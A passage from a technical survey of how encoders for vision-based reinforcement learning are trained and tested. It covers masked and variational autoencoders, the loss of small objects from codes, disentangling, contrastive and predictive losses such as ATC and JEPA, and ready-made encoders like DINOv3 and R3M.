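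Scattered blank pixels are easy to fill in because the average of the surrounding pixels is usually close. A blank rectangle is harder because it removes the surrounding pixels too. For DARLA, Higgins and colleagues picked two random horizontal and two random vertical positions and set every pixel in the rectangle they bounded to zero. On average, such a rectangle covers a ninth of the image, though some are far larger. To fill one in, the network has to predict how a wall continues or what the rest of a half-hidden object looks like.

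### Masked autoencoders

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, took this much further. Their method divides a photograph into 196 square patches, removes 75% of them at random, and passes only the remaining 49 to the encoder. A small decoder then takes the encoded patches and a placeholder marking the position of each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss covers only the missing patches.

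The high share of missing patches matters because neighbouring patches look so alike that the network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. Removing most of the image forces it to work out what the scene contains. He and colleagues tested the frozen encoder by training a linear classifier on its output. The classifier reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but only 54.6% when the encoder had been trained with the least favourable share of missing patches.

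In another experiment, relevant to any frozen encoder, He and colleagues fed the placeholders to the encoder itself, and accuracy fell to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to the encoder seeing mostly placeholders during training and none afterwards.

Masking works better for large objects than for small ones. An object that fits inside one patch is hidden from the encoder three times out of four, and if the visible patches give no clue to where it was, the best reconstruction is plain background. On Atari games, *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that encoders trained by masking did worse than comparable encoders trained without it when the objects were small, and better when they were large.

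### Charging for information

A plain autoencoder can limit how many numbers the code has, but not how much each number carries. The variational autoencoder (VAE) charges for information directly. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the code is a random draw:

z = μ + σ·ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution

Training maximises

E[log p(o|z)] − KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

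The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws. The second measures how far the encoder's output distribution q lies from a fixed standard normal distribution p. For each number in the code, it equals

KL = ½·(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each number in the code as a noisy channel. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the number is pure noise, so it gives the decoder no information and its KL divergence is zero. To send information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the KL divergence. For example, if the means have a variance of 0.99 across the images and σ is 0.1, the average KL divergence is 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. This average is an upper limit on the information the code carries.

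The β-VAE multiplies the charge by an adjustable number:

E[log p(o|z)] − β·KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A higher β makes information more expensive, so the code keeps less of it.

Because of the noise, training also tends to give similar images nearby codes. When the draws for two images overlap, the decoder cannot always distinguish them, and confusing them adds the least reconstruction error if the images look alike. Burgess and colleagues showed this with images of a single white blob on black. An ordinary VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four numbers, and in places a small change in the code moved the blob a long way. At β = 150, the network used two numbers, and small changes in the code moved the blob only a little. This smoother code should make a policy easier to learn, since nearby positions usually require similar actions.

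### How a small object disappears

Squared-error loss can penalise a missing object and a slight change in brightness almost equally. Suppose a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, contains a 5 by 5 object that differs from its background by 0.5. If the decoder leaves the object out, the squared error is 25 × 0.5² = 6.25. If it draws the object perfectly but makes the whole image too bright by 0.03, the error is 7,056 × 0.03² = 6.35. Few people would notice the change in brightness, but the missing object could make the task impossible.

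For a VAE, one can calculate when the best code leaves out the object. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with variance 1, the log-probability of the image is minus half the squared error, plus a constant. Drawing the object therefore raises the log-probability by 6.25/2, or about 3.1 nats. If the object can be in 16 places, encoding its position takes 4 bits, or 2.8 nats, and the training objective multiplies this by β to give a penalty. The best code includes the object at β = 1, where the penalty is smaller than the gain, but leaves it out at β = 2, where the penalty is 5.5 nats. The switch comes at a β of about 1.13.

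Assuming only sixteen places is generous, because a 5 by 5 object fits into the image in 6,400 positions. Specifying one of them takes 8.8 nats, which even at β = 1 is more than the 3.1 nats gained by reconstructing the object. The encoder could store a rough position instead, but the decoder would then have to draw a faint smear, which recovers only part of that gain.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. If the decoder's variance is 0.01 instead of 1, leaving out the object adds 312 nats to the reconstruction loss. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared error by about 65,000. This is one reason a β from one paper cannot simply be reused in another. Higgins and colleagues used a β of 175 for images of a robot arm and a β of 1 for a 3D game in which they measured the error differently.

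Burgess and colleagues measured which properties of an image are still transmitted as the limit on information tightens, using images of a white shape that varied in position, size, outline and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true values of these properties, and it learned how precisely to transmit each one within a fixed total limit. At 3.1 nats, it transmitted only position. It also transmitted size by 7.3 nats, outline by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The order reflects how many pixels are wrong when a property is missing. Rotation is the first property lost as the limit tightens, even though a robot may need it to grasp the shape.

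Small objects have disappeared in a number of games:

- In Pong, the ball is the most important thing on the screen, and *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that a VAE mostly ignored it.
- *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) compares two autoencoders on the same game. Their mean squared errors were similar, but one drew the ball sharply and the other almost lost it in one of the images.
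- The Doom autoencoder rebuilt walls, floors and health packs well. It drew a nearby red jar, which harms the player, as something like a health pack, and it left out a distant jar while drawing health packs at the same distance.
- In *Drama* (2024), the smallest version of an agent often lost the ball when predicting future frames of Breakout. A larger version with a better autoencoder usually kept it and played better.

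The Pong comparison is the most useful warning, because it shows that a low average reconstruction error is no evidence that the code includes the ball. Confusing two objects, as in the Doom case, is arguably worse than omitting one, since a policy that receives similar codes for a jar and a health pack may send the agent towards the jar.

Training an encoder to rebuild the image can work well when the task depends on something large in it. Prakash, Horton and colleagues (2019), in *On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning*, had a person drive a simulated toy car to collect 5,000 images, trained VAEs of three sizes on them, and trained a policy on each code. After 150 episodes these agents reached a reward of about 2,500, while an end-to-end agent stayed around 400. Prakash and colleagues expect end-to-end training to catch up eventually. The smallest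 VAE blurred the road, and its policy took 40 to 50 episodes to reach a reward of 2,000, compared with 20 to 30 for the other two. The largest VAE had a lower squared error than the middle one (18.5 against 23.5), but the extra detail made no visible difference to how well the policy learned. Both codes already contained the car's position and the shape of the road.

### When the background takes over

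A busy background creates the opposite problem by filling the code with details the policy doesn't need. Suppose a video plays behind the 5 by 5 object and its overall brightness typically varies by 0.2. Ignoring this variation adds a squared error of 7,056 × 0.2² = 282, so a single number that tracks it lowers the reconstruction loss by about 141 nats. Tracking it closely takes around 3 nats. The background's brightness is therefore still worth storing at β = 40, well above the value at which the code drops the object. Raising β removes irrelevant detail, but only after it has removed small relevant objects.

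World models are networks that learn to predict how the code changes after each action, and recent work on them has focused on this problem. Many of them learn their codes by reconstruction. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that reconstruction works when backgrounds are still and the important objects fill the scene, but that performance is much worse with clutter or small objects. The method keeps the decoder but filters the image before encoding, using a learned map of which regions to let through.

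*StarWM* (2026) also keeps the decoder and limits reconstruction to selected regions. It selects them without using rewards, based on which things the agent's actions affect or which move predictably, and it clearly beat ordinary reconstruction when the scenes contained distractions. But its map divides the image into only 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects, so the code may still omit the ball even if it excludes the background.

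Other researchers drop the decoder. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train the code to contain enough information to predict the reward and the next code. They report the best results so far on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with visual distractions. Like the earlier bisimulation methods, theirs needs rewards.

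### Changing what the loss measures

A designer can weight the pixels instead of counting them all equally. The Pong study weights each pixel by how strongly it affects a trained agent's output, so the ball counts for more. This is useful for studying an existing agent, but a designer training the first encoder has no such agent.

Another option is to compare features in place of pixels:

L = ‖J(o) − J(ô)‖²

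J passes an image through part of another trained network and returns its internal activations, which the loss compares for the original and rebuilt images. A feature that responds to balloons can change by the same amount whether the balloon covers 25 pixels or 2,500. Higgins and colleagues used this loss, with J taken from a denoising autoencoder, after objects vanished from the rebuilt images of the 3D game. The loss can restore an object only if J's features capture it, and a denoising autoencoder can also miss objects because it too learns from squared pixel error. However, its training doesn't penalize the information in its code, which is an advantage.

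A third remedy changes the form of the code. Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, force the encoder to output positions. Its last layer produces a set of maps, each showing how strongly one learned feature responds at every point (i, j) of the image. For each map, the encoder turns the responses a into weights that add up to 1 and takes the average position:

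sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ/α) / Σ exp(a/α)

f = (Σ i·sᵢⱼ , Σ j·sᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the whole map, and α is a learned number that controls how much the strongest response dominates. For example, if α = 1 and a row of three points has responses 0, 0 and 4, the weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, and the average position is 2.95, very close to the third point. Each feature contributes only its two coordinates to the code, so the code has no direct way to store textures or brightness. The decoder is a single linear layer that reconstructs a small grey version of the image from these coordinates.

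Finn and colleagues used the method on a real robot. They first trained a controller on the arm's joint angles and positions, without camera images. It rarely succeeded, but it moved the arm through the relevant area while a camera recorded images. They trained the autoencoder on those images, then trained a second controller on the feature points, their velocities and the state of the arm. The feature points from an image of the finished task defined the goal. The robot learned to push a block, scoop up a bag of rice with a spatula and hang a loop of rope on a hook. The feature points worked better than more standard codes for rebuilding images and for control.

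The formula returns a position even when the object is absent. If two identical objects are in view, the average falls between them, where there may be nothing. The loss is still squared pixel error, so there is no guarantee that any of the points will track a small object.

Object masks deal with that more directly. A mask is an image in which the pixels of a chosen object are 1 and all others are 0. If the decoder rebuilds the mask instead of the photograph, the background's texture and brightness no longer take up space in the code. Leaving out the 5 by 5 object now produces a squared error of 25 instead of 6.25. However, somebody has to supply the masks, and so must decide in advance what matters.

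*DEAR* (Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba, 2024) uses masks of the robot, which a simulator can provide automatically, and splits the code into a part for the robot and a part for its surroundings. A decoder rebuilds the robot's mask from the first part, and a second loss pushes the two parts towards being at right angles. This is a weak form of separation, because the lists (x, 0) and (0, x) are at right angles and contain the same information. On three control tasks with a new background in every episode, DEAR was at least 25% more sample-efficient than an earlier method that rebuilt the full image as well as the mask. Pore and colleagues trained the encoder and policy together, but neither loss needs a reward, so a designer could use both in a separate first stage.

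### What disentangling is for

A code can contain all the information the task needs and still be hard for a policy to use. Suppose the walls change to a colour the agent has never seen. If every number in the code depends partly on wall colour, every number may change, leaving the policy with a code unlike those it was trained on. In a disentangled code, only the number for wall colour changes, while the numbers for the objects and their positions stay in their usual range. A policy that doesn't use the wall-colour number will be unaffected, though a policy can still rely on it, as in the fruit example.

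Burgess and colleagues suggest why a β-VAE might produce such a code. Some factors reduce the reconstruction error more than others, so they are worth storing more precisely. Each number in the code has independent noise, so the encoder can give two factors different precision only by storing them in different numbers. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain why an encoder would separate two factors that reduce the error equally.

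Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that there is a general obstacle. Suppose that the images vary in two independent factors, the lamp's brightness a and the cup's position b, and that each has a standard normal distribution. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A program that draws scenes from u and v can recover a and b from them and produce exactly the same images, equally often, so the images can't be used to determine which pair is the real one. Moving the cup changes one number in the code (a, b) but both numbers in the code (u, v).

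The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors that has a probability density: there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every number without changing the distribution of the images. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling can still work, but that success depends on assumptions built into the network and true of the data, which researchers should state.

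Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six strengths of the penalty, seven datasets and 50 random starting points for each combination. The random start and the strength of the penalty affected the result more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) had suggested choosing β with a few labels or by looking at the images. For DARLA, Higgins and colleagues varied one number of the code at a time and looked at what changed in the rebuilt image, a check that relies on a person for knowledge the images lack.

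Most of the methods try to make the numbers in the randomly drawn code uncorrelated, and they generally succeed. But people normally use the mean code μ afterwards, without the noise, for example as input to a policy. As the penalty rose, the numbers in the mean code generally became more strongly related to each other, except with one method that penalises this directly.

### Disentangling methods after DARLA

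Later methods for reinforcement learning mostly add information that separate images do not contain. The blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes two of them, both developed by its authors. TED is an auxiliary loss that uses the order of images in time. It trains a classifier to tell codes of consecutive images from codes of images that are not consecutive, and the classifier must examine each number in the code separately. A lamp may keep the same brightness while a cup moves, and such differences push the encoder towards storing brightness and position separately. When the colours changed to ones not seen in training, an agent with TED recovered faster than the same agent without it. The agent kept learning after the change, so this result concerns adaptation.

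CMID, the other method, is for factors that occur together in training. If aggressive drivers often have green cars, independent numbers for "green" and "aggressive" would misdescribe the data, and a method that requires independence may merge the two. CMID requires only that the numbers be independent once the earlier codes and actions are known. In one test, the colour of a simulated cart and pole was strongly correlated with its build, and each build needed a different policy. After the experimenters reversed the correlation, the agent's performance dropped little or not at all. According to the post, disentangling has no common definition for correlated factors, and there is no way to measure it.

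*Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) returns to DARLA's goal of zero-shot transfer. It criticises the common practice of training on randomly recoloured images and then testing on new colours, because the training images may be too similar to the test images for the test to show much. Its method learns a disentangled code and adds a step called association. When an unfamiliar image produces an unfamiliar value for one number in the code, this step replaces that value with one known from training and leaves the other numbers alone, so the policy receives only familiar values. The replacement is harmless if the number represents wall colour, but if it represents something the task depends on, the policy acts on a false value.

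*ManiVID-3D* (2025) separates features that depend on the camera's viewpoint from features that do not, so that a robot arm can work from a new camera position. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of related images together and pushes others apart. *Disentangled World Models* (2025) first trains a β-VAE to predict the next frames of videos full of distractions, without any record of actions, and then transfers what it has learned to a world model for the task. The order of frames helps here, as it does in TED, but action-free video cannot show which moving objects the agent will control.

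*CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the code into a part that the agent can control and a part that it cannot. It plans with only the first part, on the assumption that visual distractions end up in the second. In a game with a paddle and falling fruit, such a planner would have no information about the fruit, because the agent cannot control it. *CausalDreamer* (2026) divides its code into groups of numbers and treats some of them as relevant to the reward. Its six altered tasks change the background, the object or the layout of a maze, and none of the altered versions appears in the training data.

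## Encoders trained by comparison or prediction, and ready-made encoders

An encoder can also learn without reconstructing the image, by matching images that belong together, predicting the encoding of a later image, or inferring which action the agent took between two images. These losses don't weight objects by how many pixels they cover, so a small ball can matter as much as a large wall. But the encoding will include the ball only if the ball helps with the training task. Designers who don't want to train an encoder can download one already trained on millions of images.

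### Augmented Temporal Contrast

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to pick out a related image from a set of unrelated ones. In Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), proposed by Stooke and colleagues, the related images are a frame (the anchor) and another from one or three steps later in the same episode (the positive).

ATC first shifts each image at random by up to four pixels in each direction, so that exact pixel positions are a poor guide to the match. The encoder E turns the anchor into a code, and a linear layer compresses the code into a shorter list c of 128 or 256 numbers. A small network h then adjusts this list to predict the later frame:

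p = c + h(c)

A *momentum encoder* processes the positive. It is a copy of the encoder and the linear layer, and after every update its weights φ̄ move slightly towards the originals, φ:

φ̄ ← 0.99·φ̄ + 0.01·φ

The targets therefore stay fairly steady while the encoder changes. If c̄ⱼ is the momentum encoder's output for candidate j, the score for matching anchor i with that candidate is

lᵢⱼ = pᵢ·W·c̄ⱼ

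where W is a learned matrix. The correct candidate for each anchor is its own positive, and the positives of all the other anchors in the batch serve as wrong answers. The loss, called InfoNCE, is the average over all anchors of

−log [ exp(lᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct candidate. If the correct candidate scores 3 and two others score 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. A network that could not tell the candidates apart would give each a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10. The gradient pushes the correct score up with strength 0.16, which is 1 minus its probability, and pushes the wrong scores down with strengths 0.11 and 0.04. Of the wrong candidates, the one that looks most like the correct one therefore has the most influence on what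 the encoder learns.

The policy later uses only the output of the encoder E, and the designer discards everything after E. ATC needs neither rewards nor actions. Because it doesn't use actions, it is one of the state-only losses that Rakelly and colleagues showed can give the same representation to situations in which the agent needs to act differently. The support for ATC therefore comes from experiments.

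### How ATC compared with end-to-end learning

In their first experiments, Stooke and colleagues trained the encoder on ATC alongside the policy, without the reward gradient.

- In all six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to move and balance, the agent did about as well as an end-to-end agent or better. It learned much faster in a task that gives a reward only once a swinging pole stands upright.
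- DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator, includes the laser-tag game in which only the ATC agent began to score. In a maze with a goal object that rarely came into view, the agent did slightly worse than the end-to-end agent until the experimenters trained the encoder more often on images from high-scoring stretches of play. It then did better, although this fix uses the reward to choose the images.
- In Atari games, where ATC alone kept up in five of eight, using it as an auxiliary loss, or only to set the encoder's starting weights, clearly helped in six. Space Invaders gained from starting weights learned on 100,000 steps of random play.

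A second set of experiments tested strictly two-stage agents, whose encoders were trained in advance and then frozen. In four control tasks, ATC did as well as or better than a variational autoencoder and a contrastive loss that matches two shifted copies of the same frame. It was the only method that equalled or beat end-to-end learning in all four. In DeepMind Lab, it did about as well as two established methods in the maze and much better at laser tag. The ATC agent beat the end-to-end agent in three of four Atari games, and no other reward-free loss matched end-to-end learning in Gravitar or Breakout.

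The paper calls the pretraining images "expert demonstrations", but they came from partly trained agents. For the control tasks, they came from the first 50,000 steps of an agent learning the same task, including 5,000 random actions. For Atari, they came from agents that had trained for 15 million steps. These agents had learned from rewards, and their images showed situations that a random agent would rarely reach. Every loss was trained on the same images, so the benchmark compares the losses fairly, but it provides little evidence of how a two-stage agent would do on a task that no agent has yet learned. The choice of images may also explain why ATC did badly in Breakout when trained alongside the policy but well when trained beforehand on images from an agent that already played well.

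Stooke and colleagues also trained a single encoder on images from four control environments for only 20,000 updates, froze it, and used it in four other environments. Three of those contained bodies the encoder had never trained on: a hopper, a pendulum and a finger. Agents using this encoder did as well as or better than end-to-end agents in all four. The new images were out of distribution for the encoder, but the policy trained on them with rewards in each environment, so the result supports reusing an encoder but does not show zero-shot transfer.

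Atari games share much less visual structure. An encoder trained on eight games at once gave lower scores in three of them than encoders trained on one game each. Doubling the number of filters in each layer partly restored those scores, so the original network was probably too small. Encoders trained on seven games and tested on the eighth gave lower scores in most cases, but the scores stayed well above those from a frozen encoder with random weights.

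### High accuracy without the ball

Most of the pretrained ATC encoders picked the correct frame out of hundreds more than 90% of the time. This accuracy did not predict how well the policy would later perform. Random shifts made the matching harder, so they often lowered the accuracy while improving the agent's score.

Stooke and colleagues mapped where in Breakout images each encoder responded most strongly. A poor encoder, trained without random shifts, responded mainly to the paddle. The encoder trained with the full version of ATC responded near the ball, as did the encoder of a fully trained end-to-end agent.

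This can happen because picking one frame out of 512 takes at most nine bits of information, which the position of the paddle and the pattern of remaining bricks may supply. Once the contrastive encoder picks the right frame almost every time, the loss is close to zero and the gradient does little to make it record the ball as well. An autoencoder leaves out the ball for a different reason, which is that the ball covers few pixels.

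To make the wrong answers harder in Breakout, the experimenters filled each batch of 512 frames with 32 stretches of 16 consecutive frames, so that many wrong answers came from just before or after the right one. The bricks hardly change over such a short time, but the ball moves. These batches improved the agent's score considerably in Breakout and made no difference in the other Atari games they tried.

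In other example scenes, the ATC encoders responded only to the important objects, while encoders trained on reward also responded to the score display. This fits Higgins and colleagues' argument that reward can tie an encoder to irrelevant details, but a few example images are weak evidence.

### Storing codes instead of images

A frozen encoder always gives the same code for the same image, so an agent can store the codes in its memory of past experience and discard the images. In the control tasks, an observation holds three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. Its code is a 7 by 7 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, or 1,568 in total.

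Random shifts during policy training improved results in the control tasks even with a frozen encoder, but each shifted image had to be encoded again. Shifting the encoded grid by a whole cell was too much, since one cell corresponds to eight pixels. Stooke and colleagues therefore shifted it by a fraction of a cell, replacing each value with a weighted average of its four nearest neighbours. In one dimension, a shift of a quarter of a cell replaces the value a with 0.75·a + 0.25·b, where b is the value next to it. A maximum shift of half a cell, equivalent to the original four pixels, worked as well as shifting the images. The policy could then train without running the encoder on any stored experience.

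### Predicting codes

A contrastive loss needs wrong answers to compare with. An encoder can instead learn by predicting the code of the next observation directly. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, give the simplest version as the average of

‖T(E(oₜ)) − sg[E(oₜ₊₁)]‖²

where T is a small network that makes the prediction. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient" and mean that training treats the second code as a fixed target. Methods of this kind are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

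The obvious danger is *collapse*. If the encoder gives every image the same code, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero. The stop-gradient prevents training from moving the target towards the prediction, but a constant code still has zero loss. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method does not collapse if it starts from suitable weights. In practice they also add a penalty,

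½·average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)² − average of ‖zᵢ‖²

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the codes of two different observations. The first term pushes the codes towards right angles to each other, and the second stops them from shrinking to zero. For a code of 50 numbers, the lowest value a constant code can reach is −0.5, while codes that spread equally in all 50 directions can reach −25.

Their full method predicts further ahead, learning the discounted sum of all future codes under a given policy. It trains each prediction to equal the next code plus γ times the following prediction. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the predictions, so the encoder can be trained to suit many possible rewards without using any of them. Across 65 tasks of moving, navigating and handling objects, the method did as well as or better than earlier ones, especially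 when the observations were images.

Predicting codes also avoids using capacity on unpredictable details. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies a JEPA to video of robot-assisted surgery, gives smoke and glare on the instruments as examples. Every such pixel that an autoencoder gets wrong adds to its loss, but a JEPA's encoder can leave these details out of the code.

The training loss is hard to interpret because the encoder produces both the predictions and their targets. The loss can fall simply because the codes have become easier to predict, so *OmniRAS* relies on probes to judge the encoder. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) describes a related failure. Continued training on robot video at a high learning rate reduced a measure of how many independent directions the codes used from 300 to 158. A lower rate avoided this drop, but a probe for whether the robot was touching something did no better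 than before.

Velocity is another weak point, since a single frame does not show motion. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a target made by encoding a single frame cannot contain velocity, whatever the encoder. To fix this, the paper splits the code into one part for position and one for motion, which also improved planning.

### Recovering the action

For the inverse loss, a network called an inverse model takes the codes of two successive observations and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises

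−log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

Here q is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent took. Collapse is not a danger, because identical codes would give the model no way to tell actions apart. The weakness is that the code can omit whatever the agent does not control, as Rakelly and colleagues found with the falling fruit.

Stooke and colleagues included an inverse model in their Atari comparison, and ATC did better. They also tried adding actions to ATC, both as an input to its predictor and as a prediction target, and saw no immediate large improvement. One likely reason is that in a game such as Breakout the paddle's movement reveals the action almost completely, so an inverse model can infer the action while encoding little about the ball.

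Ordinary video does not record actions. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) covers latent action learning, in which a model learns its own description of what changed between frames and uses this description as the action. The method cannot identify which changes a future robot will be able to cause, so Misra and colleagues' example of the many mazes also applies.

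### Ready-made encoders

Many robotics researchers now start from a published encoder. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained *DINOv3*, a successor to DINOv2, on photographs from the web. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) trained *V-JEPA 2.1* on images and video. Other groups chose material closer to a robot's work. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained *R3M* on first-person video. Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) also used first-person video to train VC-1, the encoder in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes an encoder trained on recordings of robots.

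| Encoder | Training images | What it learned to do | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Curated web images | Match different crops of an image; predict codes of hidden patches | A code per 14-pixel patch and one for the image, each with 1,536 numbers in the largest version |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion web images, plus public collections | The same, while keeping patch codes distinct | A code per 16-pixel patch and one for the image, each with 4,096 numbers in the largest version |
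| V-JEPA 2.1 | Images and video | Predict codes of hidden and visible patches | Codes for the patches of an image or clip |
| VC-1 | 5.6 million images from first-person video and ImageNet | Rebuild the pixels of hidden patches | Codes from a vision transformer |
| R3M | 5 million frames of first-person video | Order frames in time; match video to descriptions | One code per image |
| *Leap-VLA* | 73 million frames from 62 robot datasets | Masked training on images, motion and depth | Codes for separate regions of the image |

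DINOv2 and DINOv3 both train a student network to match a teacher, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student receives small crops of a photograph and learns to match the teacher's output for larger crops. It also learns to match the teacher's codes for patches hidden from the student. The training spreads the codes in each batch apart to prevent collapse.

These two tasks can conflict. In long training runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, while accuracy at outlining objects fell after about 200,000 steps. The codes of individual patches had become too similar to those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. The remedy was to keep an early version of the network and, late in training, add the loss

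‖X·Xᵀ − X₀·X₀ᵀ‖²

Each row of X is the current code of one patch, scaled to length 1, and X₀ holds the early network's codes. The product X·Xᵀ gives the similarity between every pair of patches, so the codes can change as long as these similarities stay the same. The outlines improved within 10,000 steps. The largest DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion weights, which is too many for most robots. The team also trained smaller networks to imitate it, and one with about 300 million weights performed almost as well.

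Good patch codes seem to matter a great deal for robots. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports unstable training in an attempt to build a large predictive model of robot scenes on V-JEPA 2, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2.1. The two encoders classify images and videos about equally well, but V-JEPA 2.1 scores 47.9 to V-JEPA 2's 24.4 on a test of labelling every pixel, and its error in estimating distance is less than half as large. *RoboJEPA* suggests that the robot model needed this spatial detail, although V-JEPA 2.1 was also the larger network in this comparison. Mur-Labadia and colleagues attribute the better patch codes partly to a loss that covers visible as well as hidden patches, and report a gain of 20 percentage points in grasping with a real robot.

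The main argument for using a video encoder is that it can capture motion. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first V-JEPA, found that V-JEPA did well on tasks that depend on fine movements, and better than large encoders trained on still images.

R3M combines three losses. For the first, Nair and colleagues take three frames in order from one video and use InfoNCE to pull the codes of the first two together, with the third frame and a frame from another video as wrong answers. The second loss trains a network to judge whether the change between two frames fits a written description, such as putting an apple on a plate. The third penalises large numbers in the code, to keep it compact. The descriptions direct the encoder towards objects that people handle, an advantage over a loss that treats all pixels alike. But Zhang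 and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that captions rarely mention exact positions or points of contact, so training on captions does little to make an encoder record them.

Nair and colleagues trained a real robot arm by imitation, using a frozen R3M encoder and 20 demonstrations per task. The arm succeeded more than half the time on average across tasks that included folding a towel and putting lettuce in a pan. Because the policy learned by imitation, this result is evidence about the representation but not about learning from reward.

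VC-1 is a masked autoencoder like that of He and colleagues, trained on frames from more than 4,000 hours of video of people handling objects and walking through buildings. Majumdar and colleagues first compared existing encoders on 17 tasks, keeping them all frozen, and found no overall winner. R3M was best at handling objects on a table, but it succeeded only 31% of the time at finding a place shown in a picture, compared with 68% for MVP, an earlier masked autoencoder. VC-1 had the best average, by 1.2%, but other encoders beat it on some tasks. Adding more varied training images raised the average but didn't improve results on every task.

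The experiments with *Leap-VLA* give a more specific reason to train on robot images. With weights trained on driving videos, the network gave nearly identical codes to different robot scenes. Their average similarity was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction, so a policy using this encoder would have had little information for telling scenes apart. After training on robot video, the similarity between different scenes fell to 0.58, while codes from the same scene stayed at 0.99.

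A group can also train an encoder on a modest amount of its own recordings. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) trained its encoder for picking up objects on 16.3 hours of demonstrations from 289 environments. It used MoCo, the contrastive method from which ATC took its momentum encoder.

### Connecting a ready-made encoder to a policy

A large encoder's output can be long. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest DINOv2 network produces 256 patch codes of 1,536 numbers each, or 393,216 numbers in total, more than twice as many as the image contains. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* averages the patch codes into a single list of 1,536 numbers, so the policy needs only about 210,000 trainable weights. Averaging can hide a small object, because the patch that contains it makes up only 1/256 of the result. The alternative is to give the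 policy all the patch codes and a larger network to process them.

A policy that uses codes of still images needs some information about motion. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave one type of agent the codes of the last three frames, but frozen encoders did not make its agents learn faster than training from scratch did. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) instead passes a short clip through a frozen V-JEPA 2, which encodes the frames together.

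Small objects remain difficult. Zhang and Deng note that thin cables and small screws cover only a few pixels at the image sizes robots usually use. They attribute this to the computation that larger images require, not to the encoders, several of which can accept larger images. Doubling the width and height from 224 to 448 pixels raises the number of DINOv2 patches from 256 to 1,024, and a robot with several cameras must process that many for each camera. Another option is to fine-tune the encoder for the task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that a robot policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials with a fine-tuned DINOv2 and 77.2% with a frozen one.

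## Testing the encoder before any policy is trained

A designer can choose among several encoders by training policies on all of them, but this takes a lot of computation. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated robot finger. Learning to reach for a cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as training a small network to read the cube's position and similar facts from the encoder's output. Learning to push the cube took about ten times as much as learning to reach for it. Tests that need less computation can narrow the choice, though an encoder can pass any of them and still be a poor basis for a policy.

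### Looking at rebuilt images

The easiest way to test an autoencoder is to look at how it reconstructs images from outside its training set. If the decoder draws an object in the right place, the code must contain information about that object. A missing object is weaker evidence that the code lacks this information, since a poor decoder may fail to draw something the code contains.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, made a million simulated images of the robot finger beside a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. Seven properties vary: the finger's three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. With the small networks common in earlier work on disentangling, none of their autoencoders captured all seven. The cube's rotation and the angle of the lowest joint were the hardest, probably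 because they change few pixels. A much deeper network usually captured all seven, but Dittadi (2022) reports in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* that the rotation was sometimes lost when the penalty on information was too strong. A cube at the wrong angle is easy to overlook in a small image, so it helps to check separately each property that the task needs.

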